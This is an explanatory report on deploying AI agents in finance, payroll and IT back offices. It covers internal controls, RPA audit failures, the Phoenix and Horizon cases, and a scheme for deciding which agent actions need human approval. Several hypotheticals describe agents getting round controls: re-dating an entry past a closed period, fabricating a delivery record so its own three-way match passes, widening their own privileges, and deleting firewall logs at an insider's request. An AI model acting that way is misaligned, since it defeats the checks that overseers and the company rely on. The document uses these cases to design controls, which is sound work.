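# What autonomous agents should and should not do in corporate back offices

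## Back-office records, the agents that change them, and the controls that already exist

A company's back office consists of the internal departments, such as finance, payroll, personnel and IT, that maintain its records and systems. Staff there enroll new employees, pay suppliers, close the accounts each month and give people access to software. Most of this work ends in someone changing a record. Since 2025, software vendors have been selling AI agents that can make some of these changes. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its steps, carry them out through software tools and decide when a task is done. The harm an agent can do depends largely on its write access, which is permission to create, change or delete records or settings.

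### Four kinds of record

Payroll records hold each employee's salary, the tax and other deductions to take from it, and the bank account that receives the rest. For a routine change such as a raise, someone enters the new salary and its start date, and the next pay run (one cycle of calculating, checking and paying everyone's wages) uses the new figure. Employees tend to notice a mistake on payday, but the tax authority and the pension fund, which receive amounts calculated from the same salary, may take months to notice it.

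Personnel records list each employee's job, manager and terms of employment. In many companies, the manager field also determines who can approve an employee's leave and see their salary, so an administrator who makes the seemingly small change of updating it after a reorganization changes those permissions too. Employees depend on these records for their benefits and for fair treatment in a promotion or dismissal, and the company depends on them if a dispute reaches court.

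The ledger is the company's book of accounts, a list of journal entries whose debits and credits must balance. Shareholders, lenders and tax authorities rely on its totals. Suppose the June electricity bill has not arrived when the accountant closes the month. The accountant estimates it at $4,000 and adds that amount to both the electricity expense (a debit) and what the company owes (a credit). The balancing rule catches a typing error on one side but not a bad estimate, because the same wrong number is entered on both sides.

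IT configuration consists of the accounts, permissions and settings that control who can log in to which systems and how those systems behave. A routine change is adding a new payroll clerk to the group that can open the payroll system. Every other department depends on these settings being right because they determine who can change payroll, personnel and ledger records.

Many companies keep much of this in enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which holds a company's accounts, purchases, stock and often payroll in one set of records. These include master data, the standing records that many transactions rely on, such as a supplier's or an employee's bank account number. A wrong bank account number for a supplier misdirects every payment to that supplier until somebody notices, whereas a wrong amount on an invoice affects only one payment.

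### How an agent makes a change

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), by Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee of SAP, the German maker of ERP systems, describes the default design for agents, called ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"). A single language model receives a task, then repeatedly calls a tool and observes the result until the task is complete. A tool is any function the model may use, such as searching the employee list or writing a value into a field.

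For example, a manager's email asks for a 4% raise for J. Novak from March 1. The agent searches the employee list and finds two people called J. Novak. It reads both records, picks the one who reports to that manager, works out the new salary and calls the tool that enters it in the payroll system. The system returns a confirmation or an error message, which the agent reads before it stops or tries something else. Nobody specified this sequence in advance, and the agent would have taken fewer steps if there had been only one J. Novak.

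A robotic process automation (RPA) bot repeats fixed, rule-based steps in other software, such as opening a screen, copying a field, pasting it elsewhere and pressing save. It uses no judgment of its own. If the software vendor redesigns the screen and moves the save button, the bot stops and a person has to repair it.

The Payables Agent handles supplier invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for small and medium-sized companies. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent moves through the same pages as a human user, reads captions and tooltips, and picks each step from what it finds, because "its interaction surface and steps aren't hardcoded". A moved button therefore won't necessarily stop it. It can also read an error message on the screen and adjust what it entered.

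That last ability is useful but risky, because some error messages are about small mistakes, such as a misplaced comma, while others are controls, such as a warning that the accounts for May are closed. A bot stops at either kind, and a person has to handle the case. An agent that treats both as obstacles may get around the control, for instance by dating the entry in June.

### The controls companies built for people

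Companies have long guarded against clerks' mistakes and theft mainly through segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program may start, approve and record the same transaction. Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties* describes a version typical of small institutions, in which one person authorizes a transaction, another records it, another reconciles it, and another has custody of the asset. The college reasons that each person's work should either be independent of a colleague's or serve as a check on it.

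Several other controls rest on the same idea. Sign-off means that a second, named person approves a specific action before it takes effect. Spending limits set how much each rank can approve, so a supervisor might approve purchases up to $5,000 and a director up to $50,000. In three-way matching, a clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the company's order and the record of what arrived, and pays only if all three agree. Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing, typically the ledger's cash account and the bank's statement, and explaining every difference. The audit trail supports all of these controls by logging who changed which record, when, and the old and new values.

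Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (U.S. Code, *Management assessment of internal controls*) requires the management of companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to that assessment. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring the auditor's attestation only for the biggest companies. The SEC estimates in *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) that about 19% of public companies would then need the attestation, down from more than 35% today.

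The statute does not spell out what good controls look like, so companies mostly turn to COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private body supported by five American accounting and finance associations. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* is the common reference, and the US government's auditors keep their own rulebook, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), in line with it. The 2025 edition puts more weight on preventing errors than on finding them afterwards. Becker's *The GAO Green Book*, a training company's guide to the rulebook, gives approvals, reconciliations and segregation of duties as examples of control activities. COSO issued guidance on software robots in 2024 and, as Fulmore notes in *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close* (2026), on generative AI in February 2026.

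### One supplier payment, with people and with an agent

Suppose a company orders 40 office chairs at $300 each from a supplier it has never used. The supplier delivers 38 and bills for 40. In a company that follows the textbook, the $12,000 purchase passes through these hands:

| Step | Who does it | What that person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The office manager asks for the chairs and a director approves | A purchase nobody needs |
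| Supplier record | A master data clerk creates the supplier and phones its finance department to confirm the bank account | A fake supplier or a false account number |
| Delivery | A warehouse worker counts the chairs and records 38 | Missing goods |
| Invoice | An accounts payable clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record | A bill for 40 chairs when 38 came |
| Payment | The treasurer releases the money | A duplicate or oddly large payment |
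| Reconciliation | An accountant compares the bank statement with the ledger | Money that left without a matching entry |

The clerk holds the invoice, somebody calls the supplier, and the company pays $11,400. The controls worked because each person had different evidence, so nobody had to be especially sharp. The warehouse worker saw the chairs, and the master data clerk spoke to someone at a number that did not come from the invoice.

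One agent might instead have write access to every step. The invoice arrives by email with the supplier's delivery note attached. The agent finds no record of the supplier, so it creates one, copying the bank account number from the invoice. It finds no record of the delivery, so it enters one for the 40 chairs listed on the delivery note. The order, delivery record and invoice now agree, and the agent releases $12,000. At the end of the month, it compares the bank statement with the ledger entry it wrote, and those agree too.

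Every control in the table ran and was marked as passed. Yet the company paid for two chairs it never received, and if the email came from a fraudster, the whole payment went to a stranger. This could happen without the agent being malicious or unusually careless. Steps that used to draw on separate sources relied on the supplier's own paperwork, so the three-way match only compared the supplier's claims with each other. The audit trail is complete, but it contains only one name.

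Speed makes this worse. Microsoft's published limits allow the Payables Agent to handle up to 500 invoices a day. If the agent repeats one misreading across hundreds of small invoices, each under the threshold, spending limits based on rank offer little protection.

Microsoft designed the Payables Agent to handle only part of the chain and kept several of the old separations of duties. The agent takes PDF invoices from a mailbox, extracts the figures, looks for the supplier, suggests ledger accounts and prepares a draft. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* classifies creating a supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk actions that need a person's approval, and states that the agent never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself. The agent has its own user identity, so the audit trail distinguishes its entries from those of staff. When it creates a supplier, it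 leaves the record blocked, because companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by calling back, which the agent cannot do.

The separation depends on how a company sets up its permissions, though. The person who supervises the agent can tell it to create a supplier and can then clear the block on the same record so the invoice can proceed, unless the permissions reserve that step for somebody else. Microsoft also intends to eventually make some steps in the process optional.

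It is harder to tell whether the agent performs the three-way match. The overview lists order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported, but Microsoft's release plan gives January 2026 as the public preview date for matching, and *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*, from the user group Dynamics Communities, reports that matching works from version 27.3. A finance department would have to test its own version to know whether it has this control.

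### How far companies have deployed agents by late 2026

Some of these agents are already on sale. The Payables Agent became generally available with an update that began reaching customers on May 8, 2026, according to ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), an article issued by the Microsoft reseller Braintree. Fulmore, a professor at Texas A&M University's Central Texas campus, lists agents for the month-end close, when accountants finalize the books: those from FloQast (on sale since March 2025) and BlackLine (since July 2026), one from Microsoft in preview, and one that Workday had announced for 2026. Workday's *Payroll Agent* checks pay data, explains payslips and recommends the next action, "with human oversight at every step".

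Vendors describe these products as somewhat more autonomous than they are. Microsoft's *Plan and prepare for Dynamics 365 Business Central* promises "end-to-end" accounts payable automation, but the automation stops at an invoice ready for a person to approve. Even so, Braintree's Claire van der Merwe regards switching on such an agent as a financial control decision, unlike switching on a tool that offers suggestions, because the agent now prepares the work and the human only reviews it.

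Surveys disagree widely about how many companies use agents. McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one department, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The figures for single departments are much lower. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's summary of the same survey, gives 12% for IT, 7% for human resources and 5% for strategy and corporate finance.

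KPMG's figures for finance are about ten times higher. In its *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026), 537 of 1,013 senior leaders said their finance department had reached at least the scaling stage with agents, and 75% reported actively using some kind of AI, up from 30% in 2024.

Much of the gap probably comes from whom each firm asked and what it counted. KPMG surveyed only companies with at least $250 million in revenue, drew 58% of its sample from technology and financial services, and counted systems that act "semi-autonomously". McKinsey included small companies and used a stricter definition. Gartner (2025) also gives reason to doubt that use in finance more than doubled in two years. It surveyed 183 finance leaders in mid-2025 and found 59% using AI, barely more than the 58% it found in 2024. KPMG itself describes its two surveys as only directionally comparable.

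Adoption is lower still across the US economy as a whole. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI of any sort in at least one business function, based on US Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%.

McKinsey's departmental figures therefore seem the better guide to a typical company, though large technology companies and banks are well ahead of them. None of these figures separates agents that can change records from agents that only read and draft, so the share with write access is likely smaller. Even in KPMG's sample, which leans toward the most advanced companies, only 42% of leaders strongly agreed that they could readily produce audit evidence for the AI in their finance processes.

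## What software robots got wrong before AI agents

Before AI agents, robotic process automation (RPA) bots already changed back-office records with nobody at the keyboard. Companies and government agencies used them to match bank statements, copy figures between systems and fill in forms. Interviews and audits show that many organizations lost track of their bots, monitored them poorly and gave too many people access to them. There is far less public evidence on how often bots entered wrong data or helped somebody steal. Most writing about bot errors and fraud consists of warnings about what could happen.

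### How a bot makes a mistake

A bot that keeps running after a screen or file changes can do more damage than one that stops because a button has moved. Suppose a bot copies invoice totals from the fourth column of a weekly file. One week the file has an extra column, and the fourth column holds the tax instead. The bot enters the tax as the total for all 600 invoices, and no error message appears because the accounting system accepts any number in that field.

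A bot can just as easily make duplicate payments. If it crashes after paying 300 of 500 invoices and someone restarts it, it begins again at the top and pays the first 300 twice, unless its developer built in a check for invoices already paid. A clerk would probably have noticed either problem within a few invoices.

To commit fraud through a bot, a person usually needs access to its login or its program. An employee who can edit the program could, for example, make it replace a supplier's bank account number with the employee's own. The audit trail would then show the bot making the payment.

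All three examples are hypothetical, as is much of the literature. *Risks of Robotic Process Automation* (Brites, 2022), a master's thesis, reviews what others had written about the risks of bots. Such a review helps in designing controls, but it includes risks because someone wrote about them, whether or not they ever cost anyone money.

### What companies told researchers

The best-known research on what went wrong is *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, an interview study by four accounting researchers (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024). They spoke to professionals at various companies, including internal and external auditors, chief audit executives and IT specialists. Such interviews can show that a problem exists and how it arises, but not how common it is.

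The researchers report five problems. Companies used bots as a "Band-Aid" on a bad process instead of fixing it. Bots created control and security weaknesses. Companies underestimated the full cost, including maintenance and security. Governing the bots was difficult because companies want central control but also want their departments to experiment. Finally, employees lost knowledge of the process. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* explains that people who rely on a bot may forget how to do the task by hand.

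Several of these problems arise because people who can't program can still build a bot, which is also what made RPA popular. An accounts clerk can automate a tedious task in an afternoon without asking the IT department, which may never learn that the bot exists. In *Q&A*, a University of Denver interview (Hurst, 2023), Waddoups says one company in the study got into trouble with its external auditors because it "had no idea how many bots it had". Waddoups also mentions malfunctioning bots that put out bad data, but doesn't say how much or what it cost.

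The loss of knowledge is slower and harder to see. Say a bot has prepared the bank reconciliation for three years and the two people who used to do it have left. When the bank changes its statement format, nobody remaining knows which differences are normal. The company can't do the work by hand while someone repairs the bot, and nobody there can tell whether the repaired bot is right.

### What government auditors found

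American federal agencies began adopting bots in earnest in 2018. Their inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside each agency, later examined several programs. The most detailed public audit covers the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the government. By December 2022, the GSA had 119 active bots and had retired 24 others.

For GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), auditors from the inspector general's office compared the program with the agency's own security rules. Those rules required three kinds of monitoring, and the program carried out none of them:

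- An automatic baseline check was meant to raise an alarm if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than authorized. The program never developed the ability to do this.
- The employees who ran the bots, called custodians, were supposed to review the activity logs every week. The program never gave them access to the logs.
- Each bot was due a yearly review of its security and activities before the agency approved it for further use. The program did not complete these reviews.

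Program staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a revised policy without any of the three.

The auditors then sampled 20 active bots, which between them used 16 systems, and read each system's security plan. These plans are supposed to list everything that connects to the system. None of the 16 described the bots' access as the policy required, and seven didn't mention bots at all. The auditors picked the sample by judgment, so the result may not hold for the other systems that bots used. GSA responded to the finding by changing the requirement to a suggestion, but later agreed to restore it.

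The third weakness was that people kept access to retired bots. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots, and it failed to remove access for 55 of the custodians within 14 days, the limit that the auditors took from its access policy. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. The 13 developers who built the retired bots never lost their access. According to the program's director, nobody setting up the program had considered how to retire a bot.

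GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that the policy required only a notice to account managers within 14 days, and that it disabled retired bots promptly, which limited what anyone could do with the leftover access. It also objected to a warning that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed, saying its controls made this "technically impossible". The auditors answered that the warning was background taken from general guidance and "not an audit finding". The failures they documented were missing reviews and leftover access. An undated GSA OIG page lists four of the seven recommendations as still open.

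The auditors criticized GSA for dropping some of its monitoring rules without first working out what should replace them. GSA may have been right that those rules were impractical, but it had advice to draw on. It had written sensible rules in 2020 and had founded the government-wide group of bot users that recommended robust monitoring.

Auditors at other agencies found that the benefits of bots had been exaggerated. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said in 2022 that 14 bots were saving it 13,644 hours of work a year. Its inspector general found seven bots saving 1,015 hours, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). GSA had claimed savings of more than 240,000 hours a year without checking the figure with the people who used the bots, and its inspector general called the claim unreliable in 2023. GSA seems to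 have fixed that problem, since GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded in June that the agency had taken appropriate steps.

HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) also recommended that HUD collect the bots' logs in one place, monitor them, and remove access for people who no longer needed it. It recommended making sure that an attended bot, which an employee starts and watches, runs with that employee's own login and rights. Otherwise an employee who can't open the payroll system might reach it through a bot that can.

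In May 2019, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deployed a bot that collects information from government websites to help decide whether a company is fit to receive a contract. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration estimated in *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020) that the bot saved 2,740 hours, worth about $328,800, in its first year. The IRS had paid a contractor $376,450 to help build it. Staff may have checked companies by hand for another 1,618 contracts because managers preferred not to require them to use the bot.

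TIGTA notes in a footnote that it did not independently validate the bot's accuracy or its effectiveness compared with the manual process. The GSA auditors, who were testing compliance, didn't measure accuracy either. These audits therefore don't establish whether bots made more or fewer mistakes than clerks, but they do show that an agency could run a bot for years without collecting the evidence to find out.

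### Why so few fraud and duplicate-payment cases are public

There are few court or audit cases in which someone stole money through an RPA bot or a bot paid the same invoices twice. The GSA audit, the most detailed of the three, reports none. This scarcity does not prove that bots are safe, because cases might stay hidden for several reasons.

A private company that pays a supplier twice normally asks for the money back and tells nobody, since it has no general duty to publish an error that is small compared with its accounts. In a fraud case, prosecutors have to prove who took the money, so the judgment may leave out whether the thief typed each payment or used a bot. The company's records may not show this either. When an attended bot runs under an employee's login, as HUD's inspector general recommended, the system records the employee's name unless a separate log identifies the bot.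 That is a reason to adopt the recommendations on logins and central logs together.

Weak monitoring also hides bot errors. At GSA, the people best placed to spot a bot's processing errors could not open its logs. An organization in that position would learn of a bot's duplicate payment only if the supplier returned the money or someone caught it in a reconciliation, and might then record the cause as a clerical error.

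### COSO's 14 requirements for bots

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), COSO's guidance on bots, sets out 14 requirements in four areas. The right-hand column of the table shows the kind of failure each area would help prevent, based on the interviews and audits.

| Area | Requirements | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a bot | Check whether existing software can do the job; check whether an existing bot can; make bots follow IT rules; use competent developers who follow policy; identify the bots that matter to internal controls | Staff patch a bad process with one more bot, which may bypass a control |
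| Access | Limit who can open a bot's program code, according to their job; enforce password and security policies | Somebody alters a bot or borrows its login |
| Changes | Keep an inventory of all bots that run unattended; set up a formal process for changes; limit who can put a change into live use | The company doesn't know what bots it has, or a developer puts an untested or dishonest change live |
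| Daily operation | Configure and monitor the servers; set up a process for incidents; log departures from the bot's schedule; plan backup and recovery | A bot breaks or runs when it shouldn't, and nobody notices or can restore it |

The third area includes a new form of segregation of duties, which separates the people who handle the program rather than the people who handle the transaction. COSO recommends preventing whoever writes and tests a change to a bot from putting it into live use. For a payment bot, a developer who could insert a false account number would need a second person to release the change.

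The requirements come from an earlier paper, *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* (2024), in which Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues developed them with one Fortune 500 company. They then presented the resulting list to 84 professionals at different organizations, including auditors and accountants, whose feedback was favorable. This is decent evidence that the list makes sense to people who know the work, but it doesn't show that following the list reduces errors, which would require comparing companies' error rates before and after they adopted it.

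GSA's experience suggests that such a list can fail in practice. The agency already had written rules on monitoring and access, but they did little good because the program didn't carry them out. Custodians, for instance, were required to review logs they could not open. A company that adopts all 14 requirements still has to give the people responsible for reviewing logs access to them and check that the reviews happen.

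The 14 requirements mostly concern how a company chooses, secures, changes and runs its bots. They devote less space to checking whether a bot's output is right. COSO advises regular functional and integrity tests, but as an additional measure outside the numbered list. This emphasis is reasonable for software that does the same thing every day, because a bot that passed its tests in March should still work in June if neither the program nor the screens and files it uses have changed.

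### Phoenix: payroll errors at scale

Two larger failures show what happens when wrong records reach many people. Both involved large custom systems rather than RPA, and their histories are much better documented than those of bots because auditors and judges investigated them for years.

Canada's federal government switched its employees to a new pay system called Phoenix in February and April 2016. Phoenix was meant to pay about 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies under more than 80,000 pay rules. At the same time, the government replaced about 1,200 pay advisors in the departments with about 550 staff at a single center in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

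Employees soon reported being paid incorrectly or not at all. The Auditor General of Canada reported in November 2017 that more than 150,000 employees were waiting for a pay correction at the end of June that year. The government owed underpaid employees C$228 million, and overpaid employees owed the government C$295 million. The two totals don't offset each other, because overpaying one employee doesn't help another who can't pay the rent.

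In a second report in May 2018, the Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. To stay within budget, the executives in charge had removed or postponed more than 100 of 984 planned functions, including one for processing retroactive pay. They had also canceled a pilot in one department that would have tested the system on real work before everyone depended on it.

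The loss of knowledge that companies described to Eulerich and his coauthors also happened with Phoenix, on a much larger scale. The pay advisors who knew each department's odd cases were gone by the time the errors appeared. The remaining staff had to learn a new system, correct its mistakes and process ordinary changes at the same time, so the backlog grew. An uncorrected payroll mistake also creates more work every pay cycle, because tax and pension deductions depend on the same figures.

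### Horizon: ledger errors blamed on people

From 1999, the British Post Office introduced into its branches an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu and its predecessor ICL. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run those branches, had to cover any shortfall between the cash in the safe and the total Horizon showed. When money appeared to be missing, the Post Office generally assumed the sub-postmaster had lost or stolen it.

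Sometimes the software had created the shortfall. In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash sent to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to freeze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu later identified 112 occurrences of the same fault at 88 branches over about five years.

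More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted roughly 700 of them. In December 2019 the High Court in London ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with a special law in May 2024. Families told the public inquiry, which published the first part of its report in July 2025, that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

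The High Court also established that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. Until July 2015, the logs for the most powerful user accounts recorded when Fujitsu employees logged on and off but not what they did in between. An accused sub-postmaster therefore had no practical way to show that somebody else had altered the figures.

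The false entries balanced, so checking that the ledger balanced could not reveal them. The physical cash was an independent record, and it did not match Horizon's figures. Reconciliation is meant to find such mismatches, but the Post Office had decided in advance that Horizon was right.

### What carries over to agents, and what does not

The lessons about ownership apply to agents with little change. A company needs to know which agents it has, who is responsible for each one and which logins it uses, and it has to close those logins when it retires the agent. Someone also needs access to the logs, which have to record the actions themselves, as Horizon's did not. Agents may well spread faster than bots did, because an employee can set one up by describing a task in ordinary language.

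Phoenix is a reason to try an agent on a small part of the payroll and to keep people who can still run payroll by hand. Horizon shows that when an employee or supplier says the record is wrong, a person needs to investigate without assuming that the software is right, using evidence from outside it.

Other habits people formed with bots depend on the bot failing the same way each time. If a column moves and the bot reads the wrong one, every invoice after that is wrong in the same way, so an accountant who finds one error can find the rest with a single search and fix them together. An agent would quite likely read the column heading and avoid this error. But it might misread one supplier's invoice and handle an almost identical one correctly the next day, so finding that mistake would be little help in finding others.

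Change control is also weaker with agents. A bot's program stays the same until somebody edits it, which is why COSO emphasizes who may edit it. An agent's behavior can change when the vendor updates the language model or a supplier words an email differently, without anyone in the company approving the change. COSO also recommends that auditors be able to retrace and reproduce what an unattended bot did. An agent may take different steps when it processes the same invoice again, so auditors depend on a log of what it read and did the first time.

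The difference matters most when someone checks a sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of the 600 invoices. If the bot has read the wrong column, all 20 are wrong and the reviewer sees it at once. But if an agent gets one invoice in 100 wrong, at random, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The reviewer will usually find no errors, even though about six of the 600 invoices are wrong.

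## How to decide which actions need a person's approval

Having a person check every change an agent makes takes up much of the time the company hoped to save, but if people only check afterwards, some mistakes will already have reached a bank, a tax authority or an employee. So the company has to choose which actions need approval first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, advises that the system's designers or operators make this choice, not the agent. An agent that has misunderstood a payment may misjudge the payment's risk for the same reason.

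Companies have to make this choice for specific actions. "Update an employee record" is too broad a category, because it covers both a new phone number and a new bank account number.

### Five questions about an action

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. Many back-office changes are easy to undo only until a deadline. If an agent enters too high a salary before a Thursday pay run, a clerk can fix it in a minute on Wednesday. By Friday, the company has to recover the overpayment from the employee and correct the tax figures.

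Whether an action needs a person's approval should depend partly on how much it could cost. The estimate should include the cost of everything that follows from the action, such as all the later payments that a wrong supplier account number would misdirect.

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends partly on whether anyone would notice a mistake. An underpaid employee will probably complain on payday, but an overpaid one might not. If an agent overestimates an unpaid electricity bill, nobody outside the accounts department has a reason to object.

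An agent should get a person's approval before it changes anyone's pay, job or rights. A mistake can hurt someone before the company corrects it, even if the company loses nothing.

One test is whether the action would widen the agent's own authority. An agent could do this directly, by giving itself access to another system, or indirectly, by raising a spending limit or creating a second agent with more access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access.

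### When a review is worth its cost

For actions whose main risk is losing money, a short calculation helps. Review pays when

p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- d is the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake.
- L is the loss if nobody does.
- r is the share of that loss the company would recover without the review.
- c is the cost of the review.

A review saves money only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. Even then, it saves only what the company would not have recovered anyway. Here are two illustrative cases:

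| | Expense claim | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Chance a reviewer catches it (d) | 70% | 70% |
| Loss (L) | $80 | $80,000 |
| Share recovered anyway (r) | 90% | 30% |
| Expected saving from review | $0.06 | $392 |

The recovery rates differ because a company can usually deduct an overpaid claim from the employee's next one, while a stranger who receives $80,000 by mistake may disappear with it. If a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends five minutes on each review, c is about $3.33. Reviewing the expense claim then costs about 60 times what it saves. Reviewing the payment is clearly worthwhile, and would still just about cover its cost if only one payment in 10,000 were wrong.

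A company can use the same numbers to set approval thresholds. With these error and recovery rates, review is worth its cost above about $680 for supplier payments and about $4,800 for expense claims. A single dollar limit for everything an agent does would therefore be too strict for some actions or too loose for others.

A company won't know p or d until it has tested the agent and the reviewers. It should also count the cost of delay, such as a missed discount for early payment, as part of c, and the staff time needed to correct a mistake as part of L.

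The calculation extends a rule for factory inspection by the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage later. Otherwise, it should inspect only enough parts to know that the defect rate is stable. Deming's rule is the same formula with a perfect inspector and no recovery. In one of his examples, a department store spends $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, and one transaction in 1,000 is wrong. Each check avoids an average of $0.50 in correction costs, which is more than the $0.25 it costs, so the store should check every transaction.

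### Where the calculation fails

Deming's rule suits scattered mistakes. It depends on what the quality engineer Papadakis calls a critical assumption, that no batch reaches the inspector from a process that has gone out of control. Agents can easily break that assumption by repeating one fault across thousands of records.

If an agent handles 5,000 expense claims of $80 each, a 1% error rate could mean that about 50 are wrong. It could also mean a 1% chance that the agent has misread the travel policy and gets all 5,000 wrong, which would put $400,000 at risk. The formula gives $0.06 per claim in both cases, and by that measure, review isn't worthwhile. But if the risk is a misread policy, checking the first 20 claims would almost certainly reveal it. That check costs about $67 and saves $400 on average, even if the company would have recovered 90% of the money anyway.

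Fraudsters are another problem, because p is an average over ordinary work and they don't choose cases at random. Someone who learns that payments under $680 need no approval can send invoices for $650, and two hundred of those would total $130,000.

Rules for U.S. federal agencies partly address the risk that a fraudster will keep invoices small to avoid review. U.S. Code's *Audits by agencies* lets an agency check only a statistical sample of its payment vouchers if that saves money, and lets the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set a maximum amount for vouchers that can be sampled. In 2003 the maximum was $2,500, and GAO required each agency to use a cost-benefit analysis to set its own limit within that maximum. GAO's *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* adds that a valid plan needs "meaningful sampling of all invoices" that don't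 get a full check. If every small invoice has some chance of being reviewed, a fraudster can't rely on low amounts to escape review. A company would still need a cap on the total an agent can pay, since a sample could miss the first several fraudulent invoices.

The formula can also omit harm to people. If an agent leaves $300 out of someone's wages and the company pays it a week later, the company loses almost nothing. With L at $300 and r at 100%, the value of review is zero, even though the employee may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A company could add an amount for such harm, but any figure for a wrongful dismissal or a lost promotion would be close to arbitrary. It is better to require a person's decision in these cases than to use the formula.

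Finally, d falls when reviewers get tired. Suppose a manager reviews ten $80,000 payments a day and catches 70% of mistakes, which saves $3,920 on average. The company then adds 400 expense claims to the manager's queue, and the catch rate drops to 40%. Reviewing the claims saves about $13 a day, but the saving on the large payments falls by $1,680. Unnecessary approvals can make a company less safe, even before counting the time they take.

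### Four levels of authority

A company can use the answers to give each action one of four levels:

| Level | What happens | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | The change takes effect and nobody routinely checks it, though the system logs it | Cheap, easy to undo, and likely to draw a complaint if wrong | Reminding an employee about a missing timesheet |
| Acts and is reviewed afterwards | The change takes effect, and a person checks all cases or a sample by a set time | Moderate cost, with time left to undo a mistake | Entering a small expense claim that staff can still correct before reimbursement |
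| Proposes for approval | The agent prepares the change, but a named person has to approve it before it takes effect | Costly, hard to undo, or important to someone's pay, job or rights | Preparing an $80,000 supplier payment |
| May not act | The agent has no permission to make the change, though it may gather information for the person who does | Widens the agent's authority, destroys evidence, or needs a person's own judgment | Changing the agent's own access rights |

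A company should apply the formula last. It should first forbid actions that would widen the agent's authority, then reserve decisions about people for humans, and require approval for any action that could cause a loss too large to bear even once. It can then use the formula to sort the remaining actions. If the formula shows that an action doesn't need prior approval, the company can still check a sample of such actions afterwards.

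An agent needs much closer control when it makes decisions about employees, such as who gets a raise, than when it records decisions people have already made. If a manager has approved a 4% raise, the company might let an agent enter it and have a payroll clerk check the figure before the pay run.

The list won't cover every situation. IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default when the agent tries something with no approval policy or when the human supervisor is unreachable. This will sometimes delay harmless work, but otherwise the agent would have the most freedom in situations nobody has considered.

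### Sorting tasks into tiers

Paychex's *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations*, a guide from an American payroll company, uses a similar scheme. It sorts tasks into four tiers by how serious a mistake would be and whether someone can correct it before it reaches an employee or a regulator. In Tier 1, the agent acts alone, for instance by flagging missing time entries. In Tier 2, it checks benefit deductions and similar items, and staff review the work before the pay cycle closes. Tier 3 includes tax filings and retroactive pay changes, which a person approves first. In Tier 4, the agent gathers information and a person decides, as with executive pay or a final paycheck after a dismissal.

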